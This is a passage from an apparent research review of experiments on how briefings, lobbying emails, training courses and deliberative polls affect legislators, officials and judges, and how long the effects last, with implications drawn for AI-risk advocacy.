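The advocate had no detectable effect. Legislators assigned to the staffer were over 10 points more likely to support bills than the control group, but part of that gap was due to chance, because two popular bills came up unusually often in the staffer's group. Adjusting for this reduces the staffer's effect to about 4 points. Camp and colleagues conclude that non-partisan staff may have more credibility than outside advocates.

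The advocate may have been less persuasive than the staffer, but the experiment was too small to show it. For legislators who shared offices, Zelizer's *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”* (2018) estimates an effect of 4.4 points for the staffer (standard error 3.7) and 0.7 points for the advocate (standard error 3.6). The difference is 3.7 points with a standard error of about 5, so the advocate could easily have been as persuasive as the staffer, or more so. Researchers would need about eight times as much data to tell reliably whether a 5-point effect disappears when an advocate replaces the staffer.

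The experiment also compared only one staffer with one advocate, so any difference between them may reflect the individuals rather than their professions. Camp and colleagues say that the same staffer had given the briefings the year before, which would make him Zelizer. He may have been better at explaining bills than the advocate, or better liked. The first year's results are fairly strong evidence that a staffer's briefing works, but the evidence that an advocate's briefing doesn't work is much weaker.

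#### Three experiments with colleges' lobbyists

The other three experiments took place between 2016 and 2018 in a north-eastern state whose legislators are well paid and work all year. In two of them, a private college's lobbyist emailed nearly every legislator, asking them to tweet support for two budget items, aid for graduate students and building grants for colleges. Each legislator also received a one-page research sheet on one of the two items, chosen at random. The sheet on building grants reported, for example, that the state had funded only half of the previous year's applications. In the last experiment, the president of an association of colleges emailed some legislators about student aid but not others.

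None of the experiments increased support. In the first two, legislators were slightly less likely to tweet about the item on their research sheet than about the other item. In the last, nobody in either group tweeted.

About 180 legislators took part in both years of the building-grant and student-aid experiment, which let the researchers look for effects that lasted or accumulated. Legislators supported an item 2.4 per cent of the time if they had received the research on it in neither year, 3.2 per cent if they had received it in one year, and 1.2 per cent if they had received it in both. Apparently, neither repeating the message nor having sent it the year before increased support.

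These percentages represent very few tweets. With 180 legislators and two items, there were about 360 legislator-item pairs, and probably about 90 of them were in the group that received the research twice. So 1.2 per cent is about one tweet, compared with about two in the group that never received the research. The result makes a large lasting effect unlikely, but a small one would have gone undetected. The group that never received the research still got the lobbyist's email asking for a tweet, so the comparison can't show whether lobbying works better than no contact.

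Camp and colleagues discuss several possible reasons for their results. Legislators may keep their dealings with lobbyists off social media. They may receive too many requests to notice one more, and in the last experiment dozens of colleges were lobbying on the same issue. Some may have read the email as a sign that the lobbyist was worried about the bill's chances. The researchers argue that no single reason fits all four experiments, since one involved in-person meetings and measured cosponsorship instead of tweets. They are right, but a different reason could explain each experiment's result.

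Their most useful suggestion is that the lobbyists may have got involved too late, after other people had drafted the bills and the budget items were on their way to a vote. Lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when they can help to write a bill, change it in committee or persuade the few members who decide what gets debated. If so, an experiment that counts supporters at the end would miss most of what lobbyists achieve. This matters for AI risk because ControlAI's main achievements, a draft bill and a proposed amendment, came at that early stage.

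Camp and colleagues describe two other experiments. In one, a phone call from an interest group's employee had no effect on state legislators, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. In the other, lobbyists who took a legislator's aide out to dinner raised the legislator's public support for a budget item by 12 points, but making the same pitch in the capitol building did not. Neither result suggests that expert information is enough to influence legislators when it comes from someone with an interest in the outcome.

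Legislators say much the same. In *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, all interviewees favoured independent research agencies as a way to get more evidence into health policy, and one wanted evidence rather than lobbyists to drive ideas for bills. But people tend to tell researchers that they like research, so the experiments are better evidence.

### Emails about AI and other subjects

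Emails reach many more legislators than meetings do, which makes small effects easier to detect. The largest experiment on AI took place in late 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT. Schiff and Schiff, of Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators, inviting them to a webinar that December.

There were three kinds of email, and each came in two forms, one that stressed economic and geopolitical competition and one that stressed ethics. The first kind told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing competition between the United States and China. The second offered neutral facts and a fact sheet, and the third, the control, only introduced the think tank. Schiff and Schiff counted a legislator as engaged if someone in the office clicked on the story or fact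 sheet, or registered for or attended the webinar.

The journal article *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that engagement was 28 per cent higher for the factual emails than for the control emails, and 34 per cent higher for the stories. Stories did as well as facts, even on a technical subject. The ethical and economic versions also did equally well among legislators of both parties. Engagement was higher in well-resourced legislatures and in states with less experience of AI policy.

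These are relative increases. If 10 of every 100 offices had engaged with the control email (an invented figure), about 13 would have engaged with a story. Clicking a link shows only that someone in the office was curious. The study followed people for a few weeks at most, until the webinar, and didn't measure their beliefs. Its topics were competition, discrimination and wrongful arrest, not human extinction. It can help a briefer get a meeting, and it suggests that people who haven't dealt with AI before may be the easiest to interest, but it doesn't predict what the meeting will achieve.

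A similar experiment suggests that a click or an opened email may lead to little. Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, emailed about 6,500 state legislators twice in spring 2021 about how child abuse and neglect raise the risk of mental illness and addiction later in life. One version gave national figures, another figures for the legislator's own state, and a third added what child maltreatment costs that state's public services.

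Legislators opened the version with costs most often, probably because its subject line mentioned economic impact. About 23 per cent opened the first email in that version, compared with 18.5 per cent for national figures and 15 per cent for state figures. The increase came entirely from Democrats. The version with costs did not lead more people to click through to the policy brief, which about 3 per cent did in each version. After the first email, 16 legislators asked the researchers for advice. Over the following two months, the version with costs made no overall difference to how often legislators mentioned the subject on social media or in newsletters.

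Even the result on opened emails is uncertain. Purtle and colleagues sent every legislator in a state the same version, to keep legislators from comparing different emails. Legislators in the same state tend to behave alike, and when the researchers accounted for this, the differences between versions were no longer statistically significant. The experiment included thousands of legislators but only 50 states, which limits its ability to detect differences.

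#### A year of emails on COVID-19

More persistent contact had a measurable effect on what legislators wrote in public. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (2023), Scott, Collier and colleagues tested a programme called SCOPE with state legislators on health committees. From spring 2020 until March 2021, researchers sent about 3,000 of these legislators and their staff up to 75 emails, one or two a week, with short fact sheets on the pandemic and related problems such as addiction and domestic violence. Each email came from a named researcher, who answered replies and offered to meet. About 1,000 other legislators received none of these emails.

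Scott and colleagues then searched the legislators' social media posts about COVID-19 for roughly 200 phrases associated with research, such as "evidence-based". The legislators who received the emails wrote 24 per cent more posts containing these phrases, with a plausible range of 4 to 48 per cent. Before the programme started, the two groups used research language in health posts about equally often.

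The absolute difference is small. Over 16 months, legislators in the SCOPE group wrote an average of 1.59 such posts, compared with 1.36 in the control group. About 70 per cent of all legislators wrote none. The researchers didn't check whether the posts were accurate or whether legislators had changed their minds, and a legislator can quote statistics to defend a position she already held.

SCOPE legislators also wrote fewer posts about the need for new research. The study's summary reports a 31 per cent reduction, but the estimated ratio of 0.31 means a 69 per cent reduction. The researchers suggest this may be because legislators who receive a steady supply of studies feel less need to ask for more. If briefings on AI risk had the same effect, they could be less likely to lead to funding for AI safety research.

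Scott and colleagues kept counting posts for three months after the last email, until June 2021, but they report one total for the whole period, so their result can't show whether the effect continued once the emails stopped. They could probably find out from the same data by comparing the two groups' posts in those last three months.

SCOPE grew out of a more intensive programme, the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, which asks legislative offices what they are working on and then matches them with suitable researchers. *Federal use of research evidence*, by Green, Crowley and Scott, describes a pilot from 2016 to 2018 and a randomised trial in 2019. In the pilot, researchers worked with ten congressional offices, whose staff made 79 requests for briefs, speakers and analysis. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that the trial, in the US Congress, affected how legislators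 used research in legislation.

The team's measures are more informative than clicks. In *Tools for measuring federal lawmakers’ use of research evidence*, Long, Green and colleagues describe a survey of 80 congressional staff about how they use and value research, and a method for coding the research content of bills. These outcomes measure whether offices use evidence, not whether they come to believe a particular claim. A legislator who cites research in a bill to speed up data centre construction would count as a success. The programme also starts with questions an office already has, while a group that briefs legislators on AI risk usually raises a subject the office hasn't asked about.

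### Mayors who could act on what they heard

The longest follow-up in this group comes from Brazil. Besides surveying officials' beliefs, Hjort and colleagues ran an experiment at a convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors in late 2016, shortly before their four-year terms began. They invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors in the study, chosen at random, to an optional session on raising more local tax, and did not invite the other 937.

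The session lasted 45 minutes, about as long as a ControlAI briefing. An experienced Brazilian instructor explained that letters reminding people to pay their taxes had raised payment in several randomised trials. She showed the mayors an example letter, told them which sentences worked best, such as those stating the deadline or saying that most people pay on time, and took questions for 15 minutes. The mayors left with a printed summary. The national confederation of municipalities, a non-partisan body that many of the mayors already belonged to, hosted the session.

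Fifteen to 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the town halls and reached someone in 81 per cent of municipalities. In the control group, 32 per cent said they used tax reminders. The researchers estimate that attending the session raised this share by 10 percentage points. Mayors and tax officials gave similar answers, which makes it less likely that mayors were exaggerating to please the researchers.

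The 10-point estimate has a standard error of 5.3 points, so it only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, if at all. It applies to the 38 per cent of invited mayors who came. Averaged over everyone invited, the effect was about 4 points.

Beliefs also still differed between the two groups. Interviewers asked how much reminder letters would raise tax payment and compared the answers with the 12 per cent figure presented at the session. Answers from control municipalities were off by about 7 percentage points on average, and attending the session reduced the error by about a fifth. Tax officials who hadn't been at the convention also gave more accurate answers if their mayor had attended the session, so the information had spread within the town hall.

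Hjort and colleagues didn't measure beliefs right after the session, so it is unknown what share of the original change remained. It is also unclear how much mayors' beliefs influenced their decision to adopt the letters. Some may have adopted them because they learned that such letters exist, or because the session reminded them that tax collection was a problem. Adopting the letters may also have affected beliefs, since a town that sends them can see whether people pay. If acting on a belief helps to preserve it, a briefing that leads to some action soon afterwards may have a longer-lasting effect than one that doesn't, but this experiment can't distinguish the effect of beliefs on adoption from the effect of adoption on beliefs.

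### Messenger, timing and a ready action

The studies differ in who delivered the message, when they delivered it and whether they offered the listener something to do.

| Intervention | Messenger | Timing | Action on offer | Last measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefings on veterans' bills | Legislature's own staffer | Mid-session | Cosponsor a bill | End of the session | About 5 points more cosponsorship |
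| The same briefings | Outside advocate | Mid-session | Cosponsor a bill | End of the session | None detected |
| Emails on college funding | Lobbyists | Late, before budget votes | Tweet support | Same session or the next | None detected |
| Emails on AI policy | Think tank | Early, with no particular bill | Attend a webinar | Weeks | About 30 per cent more engagement |
| Emails on child maltreatment | University researcher | No particular bill | Read a brief or ask for advice | Two months | More emails opened, no more clicks |
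| Emails on COVID-19 | University researchers | Throughout the crisis | Reply or meet | Three months after the last email | 24 per cent more posts with research language |
| Session on tax reminders | Confederation of municipalities | Before mayors took office | Send letters | 15–24 months | About 10 points more adoption |

The staff briefings and the Brazilian session, the two interventions that changed official decisions, came from institutions that their audiences already knew and that had no obvious stake in the answer. The advocate and the lobbyists had no measurable effect. This pattern supports the idea that the messenger's credibility matters, but the lobbyists also sent emails instead of meeting people, and their study measured an outcome that rarely occurred. Only the comparison between the staffer and the advocate varied the messenger alone, and it was too small to settle the question.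 Groups that brief on AI risk can't assume that a good argument will work as well for them as it did for the Veterans Caucus, but the evidence doesn't show that they will fail.

The evidence on timing mostly supports Camp and colleagues' suggestion that earlier is better. Mayors who were about to take office had four years to use what they learned and no record on the subject to defend. Engagement with the emails about AI was highest in states that had done little on the issue. However, none of the researchers deliberately varied the timing, and the staff briefings worked well in the middle of a session. Plausibly, people absorb information when they will soon have to decide something, whether that is a vote next month or a plan for the coming term.

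Suggesting an easy action to policymakers seems to help only if they already want the result. Brazilian mayors wanted more tax revenue, and a reminder letter was cheap, uncontroversial and within their power. Tweeting was even easier, but almost no legislators did it. On AI risk, a legislator acting alone can do things like sign a statement, ask a minister a question or request a hearing. The action that campaigners most want, a ban on superintelligence, needs the support of a majority, a government and probably other countries. A 45-minute meeting might well lead to an action that one person can take alone, as the tax session did, but none of these experiments tested a request as large as a ban.

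## Training courses for officials and judges

Officials on a training course may spend weeks on one subject, write essays about it and then use it at work, so a course could well affect them for longer than a briefing. The best studies covered courses in econometrics, economics and the use of AI tools. None taught advanced AI risk, but researchers followed the officials for months or years afterwards, and in several studies they recorded what the officials did as well as what they said.

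### Econometrics for Pakistani civil servants

Every year about 15,000 people sit an exam for roughly 200 elite posts in Pakistan's civil service. Successful candidates first complete compulsory training at a government academy, where their marks help to determine their postings, and then advise ministers and carry out policy. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021) reports a randomised trial with almost a whole year's intake of these officials, referred to there as deputy ministers.

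In October 2020 each recruit asked for one of two books. *Mastering 'Metrics* is an introduction to econometrics, which uses statistics to work out what causes what. The other, *Mindsight*, is a self-help book that served as a placebo. A lottery then gave recruits a 60 per cent chance of getting the econometrics book if they had asked for it, and a 15 per cent chance if they had asked for the self-help book. The researchers could therefore compare people who had wanted the same book but got different ones.

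In November the academy's director told all the recruits to write two essays of about 1,500 words, one summarising their book and one explaining how they would use it in their job. The grades went on the recruits' permanent records. In March 2021 the two groups attended separate workshops on Zoom. The three best essay writers in each group won department store vouchers worth $80 to $150 and presented their work. Each group then watched a half-hour lecture by an author of its book and discussed it for another half-hour. Each workshop lasted about an hour and a half, so the recruits did most of the training on their own, by reading and writing.

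The researchers returned in May, six months after the recruits got their books and two months after the workshop. They asked each official to choose between a deworming programme and computer labs for the schools of Kuchlak, a small town in Balochistan. Officials of similar rank were actually facing this choice at the time. The survey recommended the computer labs, "given IT is the future", so anyone who wanted to please the researchers had a reason to pick them. Officials also estimated how much deworming raises children's earnings 20 years later. They then read that a randomised trial had found a 13 per cent rise in hourly earnings, and answered both questions again.

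Both groups' first guesses averaged about 5 per cent. The econometrics group then moved towards 13 per cent, while the placebo group hardly moved. Among trained officials who had started below 13 per cent, the share choosing deworming rose from about 40 to 80 per cent. Those who had started above 13 per cent didn't switch to deworming, which makes sense because the trial gave them no reason to rate it more highly.

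The trained officials also said they would spend $5,000 to $8,500 more public money on the results of a randomised trial, and less on data that simply compared schools with and without deworming. Training did not change how much they would pay for a senior bureaucrat's advice.

The recruits' exam results are harder to explain as politeness, because the academy set these exams as part of its normal programme. About six months after the training, the econometrics group scored 0.8 standard deviations higher than the placebo group in research methods and 0.5 higher in public policy. If scores follow a bell curve, gains of this size would move someone from the middle of the class to above 79 per cent of it in research methods and 69 per cent in public policy. The larger gain in research methods is unsurprising, because that exam covered some of the same ground as the book. Scores for teamwork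 didn't change.

#### How long the effects lasted

The paper's abstract reports that, after six months, trained officials rated the importance of quantitative analysis 50 per cent higher than the placebo group did. However, the researchers collected those ratings in March, at the end of the workshop. The ratings they collected that morning, before the lecture, are better evidence of persistence, because recruits had handed in their essays three months earlier. Those with the econometrics book still rated quantitative analysis 0.9 points higher on a five-point scale than the control group, whose average was 2.7, according to the World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?* By the end of the workshop the gap was 1.5 points. Nobody measured it in December, when the recruits had just finished their essays, so the share of the original effect that remained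 is unknown.

Mehmood, Chen and Naseer (2023) report a longer follow-up in conference slides with the same title as the paper, *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*. One year after the training, the econometrics group were twice as likely to recommend funding for policies backed by trial evidence, and recommended three times as much money. The data came from audit reports on the officials' work. The training had no effect on policies for which the researchers had provided no trial evidence. If these results hold up, they are about as good as evidence on training gets, since they concern real budgets rather than officials' stated opinions.

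The trial had only about 200 participants. Mehmood and colleagues calculate that it could detect effects as small as 0.23 standard deviations, but a simple comparison of two groups of 100 could detect only effects of about 0.4 or more. The main effects are larger than 0.4. By January 2023 the team had also trained half of a group of 230 tax officers to see whether they would send more reminder letters and collect more tax, but had not yet analysed the results.

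#### Training in altruism

In *Altruism in governance*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024) also gave junior deputy ministers different kinds of training in altruism. Those who learned about the usefulness of empathy became more altruistic by at least 0.4 standard deviations. They donated blood twice as often, but only when the blood bank asked for their own blood type. They also visited orphanages more, volunteered more often in poor schools and did better in teamwork tests.

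The econometrics course changed none of these outcomes. Its graduates were as likely as the placebo group to choose a trip to an orphanage or a day's teaching in a poor school, and their teamwork scores were the same. Each course seems to have changed the things it taught, which would be odd if recruits had simply become more eager to impress the academy. It is unclear how long after the altruism training the team measured these outcomes, so the trial is better evidence that a course can change behaviour than that the change lasts.

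### Two weeks of economics for federal judges

The longest follow-up comes from the United States, where almost half of all federal judges took the same two-week economics course between 1976 and 1998. Legal scholar Henry Manne organised it through the Law and Economics Center, a university research centre, with money from corporations and pro-business foundations. The centre paid for the judges to stay at a beach hotel and invited their families. The lecturers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote that the teaching was "far more intense than the Florida sun".

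Judges chose whether to attend the course, and those who attended differed from those who never did. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, therefore mainly compared judges who all attended, but in different years. For example, one judge might take the course in 1980 and a colleague on the same court in 1985. If only the first judge's rulings change between those years, the course is a likely cause. The course was oversubscribed for about its first decade and the organisers took judges in order of application, so some had to wait for a later session. The year in which a judge attended was therefore partly a matter of chance. Courts also assign cases at random, so trained and untrained judges heard similar ones.

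| Outcome | Change after the course | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Economics language in appeal court opinions | Up about 0.3 standard deviations | Clear for three years, then faded |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up 16–17 percentage points | Still visible within six years, and similar when later years are included |
| Conservative votes in economics cases | Up 5–30 points, from a small sample | About five years |
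| Prison sentences in trial courts | Up 6 points | Clear for two years, then uncertain |

One graduate, Judge E. Grady Jolly, wrote that the course had given him "a sound theoretical and rational structure for my decisions". In 1993 he rejected an Environmental Protection Agency plan to make local producers pay for a new water supply after groundwater contamination, partly because he wanted to deter the agency from unrestrained spending. He might have ruled the same way without the course, so the researchers needed around 200,000 appeal court cases and a million criminal sentences to measure its effect.

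The course's effect on judges' language partly faded because judges who never attended were also picking up economic ideas, which spread through American law in these years. Its effect on votes was more durable, and votes are a better guide to whether the course still mattered.

The sentencing result appeared even though the course didn't emphasise criminal law. Economists at the time argued that harsher punishment deters crime, and judges who took the course may have worked out the implication for sentencing themselves. The increase was 8 points for most crimes and 4 for drug offences, and the drug figure was too small to distinguish from zero. Friedman, who wanted to legalise drugs, often opened his lectures with that subject.

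There are reasons to doubt the larger estimates. In the main analysis, judges' votes on regulation were already shifting in the three years before they attended, so some may have signed up because their views were changing. The earlier shift disappears in some versions of the analysis, but Ash and colleagues can't rule out that some judges signed up for this reason. The estimate for conservative votes comes from a hand-coded sample of about 5 per cent of cases, and the researchers rely on the lowest figure, 5 points. That would mean the course changed about 9 per cent of the votes that would otherwise not have been conservative, a slightly lower rate than an earlier study estimated for Fox News persuading viewers to vote Republican.

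Ash and colleagues also say that their design can't estimate long-term effects. Once the second judge takes the course in 1985, both have had the training, and comparing them no longer shows what the course did. The researchers also compare new graduates with judges who attended years earlier, which assumes that the earlier judges' response had stopped changing. If it was fading instead, the new graduates would seem to have moved further than they had. Tests suggest that this problem affects only a small part of the sample.

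Judges also had contact with these ideas after the course. The centre often posted material to former participants and invited them to later events, and judges who had taken the basic course could go on to advanced ones. Graduates appointed by Republican presidents were also more likely to join the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network. The effects that lasted for years may therefore have come from two weeks of teaching plus years of reminders.

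### What AI courses have taught

The same Pakistani team registered a trial that comes close to this report's question about AI, *Training Policymakers in AI* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2021). They planned to randomly assign 300 deputy ministers to three groups of 100. One group would attend a workshop on the benefits of AI for policymaking, another would attend a workshop on its potential harms or dangers, and the third would get no training. The researchers would then examine what officials said about AI's usefulness and what policy decisions they actually made. It is unclear from the plan whether the dangers included catastrophe, and the registry entry contains no results.

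A later paper, *AI Education as State Capacity* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024), may or may not describe the same trial. It reports that AI workshops made elite Pakistani officials more willing to adopt AI and led them to allocate more money to digitisation. Randomly chosen officials were also exposed to what the paper calls AI fairness activism, which reduced both. On an online platform, citizens rated officials who had attended the workshops higher, especially for handling land disputes, and those exposed to the activism lower.

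This result suggests that both criticism and praise of AI can change officials' spending, which matters for AI risk outreach. But fairness is a different concern from extinction, and it is unclear how large the effects were or how long they lasted. The criticism also reduced funding for digitisation in general, so warning officials about one danger may make them warier of technology they have no reason to fear.

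Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, ran a larger trial that tracked judges for most of a year. They built an AI assistant called JudgeGPT for Pakistan's trial courts and randomly assigned 1,559 judges to three groups. The main group of 1,197 got the assistant and a course on using it, with six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, take-home assignments and a final project. Another 180 judges got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the remaining 182 took only the general course.

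By week 40, judges who took the specific course had logged in to the assistant nearly 60 times on average and sent it more than 200 requests, compared with about 20 logins and fewer than 50 requests for judges who had the assistant and the general course. About three months after the course, judges with the assistant were somewhat more supportive of using AI in their work than the control group, whose average was already 3.5 on a four-point scale. The difference was 0.2 points, or 0.38 standard deviations. The lecturers taught judges to check the assistant's citations and watch for bias, so the only risk the course covered was that of relying on a faulty tool.

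Most AI training for officials has similar aims, judging by what its organisers and the press report. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, says that its training series for US federal employees, run with two government agencies, has had more than 10,000 registered attendees. That figure doesn't measure what they learned. Apolitical (2025), which runs online AI courses for public servants, has polled its learners every month since July 2023, surveyed officials around the world and offered a self-assessment of readiness to use AI. These measures go beyond asking whether people enjoyed a course, but officials' ratings of themselves can't show what a course achieved without a control group. The News reports that groups at a workshop for Pakistan's trainee civil servants worked out how AI could help with health care, education and other services.

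A course evaluation can include a control group simply by varying when people take the test. *Training Minds, Shaping Policies* (2026) describes an online course in behavioural economics for officials in Latin America and the Caribbean. All the officials took the course, but they were randomly assigned to answer seven test questions either before or after it. Those tested afterwards scored 0.87 standard deviations higher. That is a large gain, but the researchers measured it soon after the course, so it corresponds to the immediate effect of a briefing. They could also have estimated persistence by testing another randomly chosen group six months later.

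### Why some effects last

The courses with lasting effects differ greatly in length. The table also includes the Brazilian mayors' session on tax reminders.

| Training | Time and work | Use at work | Last measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian mayors | 45 minutes | Sending tax reminders | 15–24 months |
| Pakistani civil servants | A book, two essays and a 90-minute workshop | Choosing policies to fund | 1 year |
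| Pakistani judges | Nine hours of lectures, assignments and a project | Research and drafting with an AI assistant | 40 weeks |
| US federal judges | Two weeks | Deciding cases | About 6 years |

In all four cases, people could use what they had learned in their ordinary work. A judge who learns to weigh costs against benefits can do so in later regulation cases, and each use reminds her of the idea. Course length seems to matter less, since the mayors' session was so short. These comparisons are loose, because the studies measured different things in different countries and none randomly varied course length.

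The evidence for practice is somewhat better. In the JudgeGPT trial, two groups of judges had the same assistant but took different courses, and the group that practised legal tasks with it used it about three times as often as the other. In the econometrics trial, everyone did both the reading and the essays, so we can't tell whether the essays added anything to the reading.

Learning alongside colleagues doesn't seem to be essential. The pandemic kept the Pakistani civil servants in their home cities, and the academy told them not to discuss the material with each other, yet the effects were large. In the United States, the course changed judges' language more on courts where few colleagues had already taken it. Trained colleagues may still matter by spreading ideas to people who never attended. That could also explain the US pattern, because it would narrow the gap in language between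 untrained judges and new graduates.

#### Incentives and selection

Career incentives can't by themselves explain the results in Pakistan, because the placebo group also wrote essays for grades and competed for the same vouchers. Judges in the JudgeGPT trial could likewise earn a certificate and a trip to a symposium in Zurich whichever course they took. But incentives probably explain why people did the work. About 90 per cent of the civil servants took part in their training, which was compulsory and counted for 5 per cent of their graduation requirements. MPs have no such incentive to read a book and write 3,000 words about it.

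Career incentives might also explain why the change lasted among the American judges. Trial judges who took the course seem to have had a better chance of promotion to a higher court under Republican presidents. Judges who hoped for promotion therefore had a reason to keep ruling in ways conservatives liked, whatever they thought of economics.

Selection is a smaller worry where a lottery decided who got the training. In Pakistan, the econometrics course had similar effects on recruits whether or not they had asked for the book, and whether their mathematics scores were high or low. The small group who tried to watch the self-help lecture instead of their assigned econometrics lecture responded much less, which suggests that a course does little for people who try to avoid it. Outreach on AI risk relies on volunteers, so it will reach few such people.

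New recruits may also be easier to influence than experienced politicians. The civil servants were just starting their jobs, had no record to defend and answered to an academy rather than to voters or a party. The American judges are a counterexample, since they were established professionals with jobs for life. But life tenure also let them act on a new idea without anyone's permission, which few legislators can do.

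#### Applying this to AI risk

Most officials have little daily use for an estimate of the chance of extinction. A legislator who comes to believe there is a one in twenty chance of catastrophe may not need the figure again until a bill comes up, so she would get little of the practice that seems to have helped the judges. If she sat on a committee that regularly heard AI companies' safety claims, a course on how to question those claims would be closer to the successful cases. Nobody in these trials taught that skill, so we can only guess whether it would last.

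Training officials to judge evidence could also make them less worried about AI. The Pakistani civil servants learned to value randomised trials and to distrust weaker kinds of evidence, and their decisions changed accordingly. No trial can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe, so an official trained in econometrics might reasonably ask for better evidence than a briefer could give.

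## Deliberative polls and assemblies, with and without politicians

A deliberative poll gives people the arguments on several sides and lets them reach their own conclusions. Most briefings on AI risk, by contrast, argue for one conclusion, and the courses in economics and econometrics each taught one way of thinking. The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had time to study it. Most participants have been ordinary voters, so the results apply to legislators only indirectly. But researchers have followed up with some of them, and with a control group, up to a year later.

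### From recruitment to the final survey

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* Organisers prepare a briefing document with the arguments for and against each proposal, and a committee whose members disagree about the subject checks it for balance and accuracy. The organisers then draw a random sample, stratified to resemble the population, and survey its members before showing them any material.

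Participants meet, usually for a long weekend, and are randomly assigned to small groups, each with a moderator. The groups discuss the proposals and agree on questions for panels of experts who hold different views. At the end, everyone confidentially fills in the same questionnaire again. Unlike a jury, the groups don't have to reach a verdict, so participants feel less pressure to go along with the others. Where possible, a control group answers the same questions at about the same times without reading the briefing or joining the discussions.

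Nobody at such an event asks for a particular answer, so demand effects should be smaller than when a campaigner visits an office. Some may remain, since participants in a project about political division could guess that the organisers hope the parties will agree.

The discussion seems to matter. Fishkin and colleagues cite experiments in which people who received only the balanced information changed their opinions little or not at all, which suggests that handouts alone may not be enough. But officials in the Brazilian experiment did revise their estimates after simply seeing a trial result. Perhaps the results differ because the officials were estimating a number, while the poll participants were judging policies they already had views about.

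### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered US voters met in Dallas for a deliberative poll called America in One Room, and 523 stayed to the end. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, had recruited them from its national survey panel, along with a control group of 844. Over a weekend, the participants discussed the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy. They alternated between discussions in groups of about 13 and question sessions with experts, each lasting 90 minutes.

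Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of these as extremely polarised. On each, at least 15 per cent of one party had chosen 0, at least 15 per cent of the other had chosen 10, and most of each party leaned the same way as its extreme members. By Sunday, the two parties' average ratings had moved closer together on 20 of them.

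Some shifts were very large. Republican support for cutting the number of refugees who could settle in the country fell from 66 to 34 per cent, and Democratic support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 83 to 59 per cent, according to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022). The participants with the strongest policy views also warmed to the other party. On a 100-point scale, Republicans in this group raised their rating of Democrats from 5 to 29, and Democrats in it raised their rating of Republicans from 8 to 24. The control group's policy views hardly changed.

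The researchers surveyed both groups again in July 2020, ten months later. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) averaged each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' average scores come from the same paper, and the last column shows the change that remained in July 2020 divided by the change over the weekend.

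| Issue | Before | End of weekend | Ten months later | Share of change left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | 29% |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | 16% |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | 13% |
| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 96% |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | None |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 | 33% |

The averages understate how far people moved in Dallas, because conservatives moved left and liberals moved right, which partly cancelled out. But individual scores also moved back towards their starting points. A third of the overall change remained, and even that disappeared when Fishkin and colleagues compared participants with the control group. Health looks like an exception, but the pandemic had begun in the meantime and gave everyone a reason to reconsider health policy. The warmer feelings towards the other party also faded.

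A weekend of balanced study with experts and people from both parties had no detectable effect on policy views ten months later. The effect of the human persuaders in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues had also almost disappeared after five to ten months. If time spent on a subject were enough to make a change of opinion last, the Dallas participants should have kept their new views much better than people who had chatted for 15 minutes. However, the Dallas participants went home to an unusually bitter presidential campaign, with partisan messages about the issues they had discussed.

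### The difference in votes a year later

In the October 2020 survey, researchers asked people how they would vote in the presidential election, and participants unexpectedly answered very differently from the control group.

| Voting intention, October 2020 | Participants (463) | Control group (710) |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 59.5% | 44.6% |
| Donald Trump | 31.3% | 40.8% |
| Third party, or won't vote | 5.2% | 4.8% |
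| Undecided or no answer | 4.1% | 9.7% |

Biden led by 28.2 points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues report that 91 per cent of participants intended to vote, against 86 per cent of the control group, but these percentages count people who named Biden or Trump. The share who would stay at home or back a third party was almost the same in both groups, so the gap in intended voting comes from people who were undecided or didn't answer. The evidence of higher turnout is therefore weaker than it appears from the two percentages.

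Fishkin and colleagues explain the results as a "civic awakening". Ten months after Dallas, participants were more likely than the control group to follow the campaign closely, to think their own political opinions were worth listening to and to know which party controlled each house of Congress. Their knowledge of party control hadn't improved by the end of the weekend, so they probably picked it up by themselves later. The differences were largest among people in the middle of the policy scale, who had started out the least engaged. On this account, participants forgot much of what had changed their minds about refugees or the minimum wage but kept paying attention to politics, which made them more likely to vote and to vote according to their policy views.

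### How well the explanation holds up

Uneven dropout can't explain the voting gap. About 89 per cent of the participants and 84 per cent of the control group answered in October 2020, and the differences between the groups in education, race, party and other characteristics were about the same as at the start. The pandemic doesn't explain it either, since participants and controls with similar policy views judged the federal response the same way.

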